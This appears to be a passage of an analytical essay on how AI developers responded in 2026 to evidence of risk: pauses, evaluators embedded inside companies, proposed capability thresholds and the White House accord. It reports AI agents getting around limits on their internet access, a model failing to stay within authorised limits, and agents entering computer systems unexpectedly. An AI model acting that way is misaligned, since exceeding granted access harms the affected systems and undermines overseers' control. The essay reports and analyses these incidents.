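| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | To improve alignment and security |
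| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, until January | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |

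Axios reported the first of these steps, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The September steps are the clearest sign that evidence can change a developer's behaviour, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work after seeing its own agents ignore their limits. It later said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

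However, OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to act. An AI that breaks into other companies' systems can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a company with no fear of an AI takeover might have paused too. The pauses show that developers respond to visible misbehaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop over a subtle sign of deception in an AI popular with customers.

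Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company put off the start of training by at least six weeks as a precaution. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Karnofsky thought the best sign of a good decision-maker was a willingness to hurt its own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead, so the decision to delay counts in its favour.

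But outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody else saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. The blogger took the earlier disclosure as a sign that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors can bring legal trouble. Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

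A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought people focused on the delay were overlooking Anthropic's other sacrifices. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its work on making models more capable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Moving senior researchers is a better sign of commitment than a delay, because it takes them away from the work that keeps a company ahead.

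Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It exempted safety research, and it decides for itself which research qualifies. Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and it remains free to change these measures too.

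### The calls for a slower pace

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. His other reason for wanting slower progress, besides the attack, was that AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI. Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an employees' letter of the same name. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
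2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Karnofsky pointed out in 2022 that companies willing to slow down together need a way to check on each other, and the evaluators could help with this. Government supervisors already do something similar at banks, where they sometimes work alongside the staff.

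Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought models had become useful enough to study that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky had similarly argued that earlier slowdowns had low value.

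Karnofsky and Amodei still disagree about how much to slow AI development. Karnofsky has said he would pause it worldwide if he could, while Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wants to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei's rivals replied within hours. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

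This fits poorly with Karnofsky's account of 2025, because he had said he would be surprised to find Musk, among others, wishing for a slowdown. Musk may have wanted one all along, in which case Karnofsky misjudged him. Or the events of the summer may have changed Musk's mind, which would support Karnofsky's earlier hope that evidence can make developers cautious. Endorsing a slower pace is also easy when nobody has defined it. Anthropic and OpenAI both went on releasing advanced models and said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

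### Why there is still no agreement on pace

In mid-September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that AI companies had privately discussed creating a safety body. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proposals for deciding when developers could move on to more powerful AI.

OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. NDTV Profit reported that they complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. OpenAI's position is very close to that of the companies in Karnofsky's 2022 example, which suggests that he went too far when he said in 2025 that coordination explained almost nothing about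 the problem.

The proposed thresholds were to be based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also did not specify who would check whether companies stayed within the limits, or what would happen if one did not. Without a trusted way to check, a company that wants to slow down still has to guess what its rivals are doing.

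Amodei wants the checks to be set by law because, he argued, a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed testers could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work.

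A law would suit the world Karnofsky described in 2025, because it would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. But passing one requires a willing government, and the Trump administration has refused to slow AI down. Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

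The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the nearest thing to an agreement among American rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Channel NewsAsia, 2026) reported. They also agreed to announce a process for monitoring whether their models enter computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

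These controls could help prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the auditors might one day check whether companies are keeping an agreement to slow down. But nothing the companies agreed to in December limits how fast they may build more powerful AI.

Progress between countries has been similarly limited. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Such reports can reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but the agreement doesn't require either government to slow its developers down. Hiscott and Hendrycks also reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development.

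Competition from China limits how long American companies can slow down. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is six months, American companies could together delay by six weeks about four times before Chinese developers caught up. To gain the extra year or two he wants for alignment research, they would need to widen their lead, perhaps through the export controls on chips that he supports, or persuade China to slow down too.
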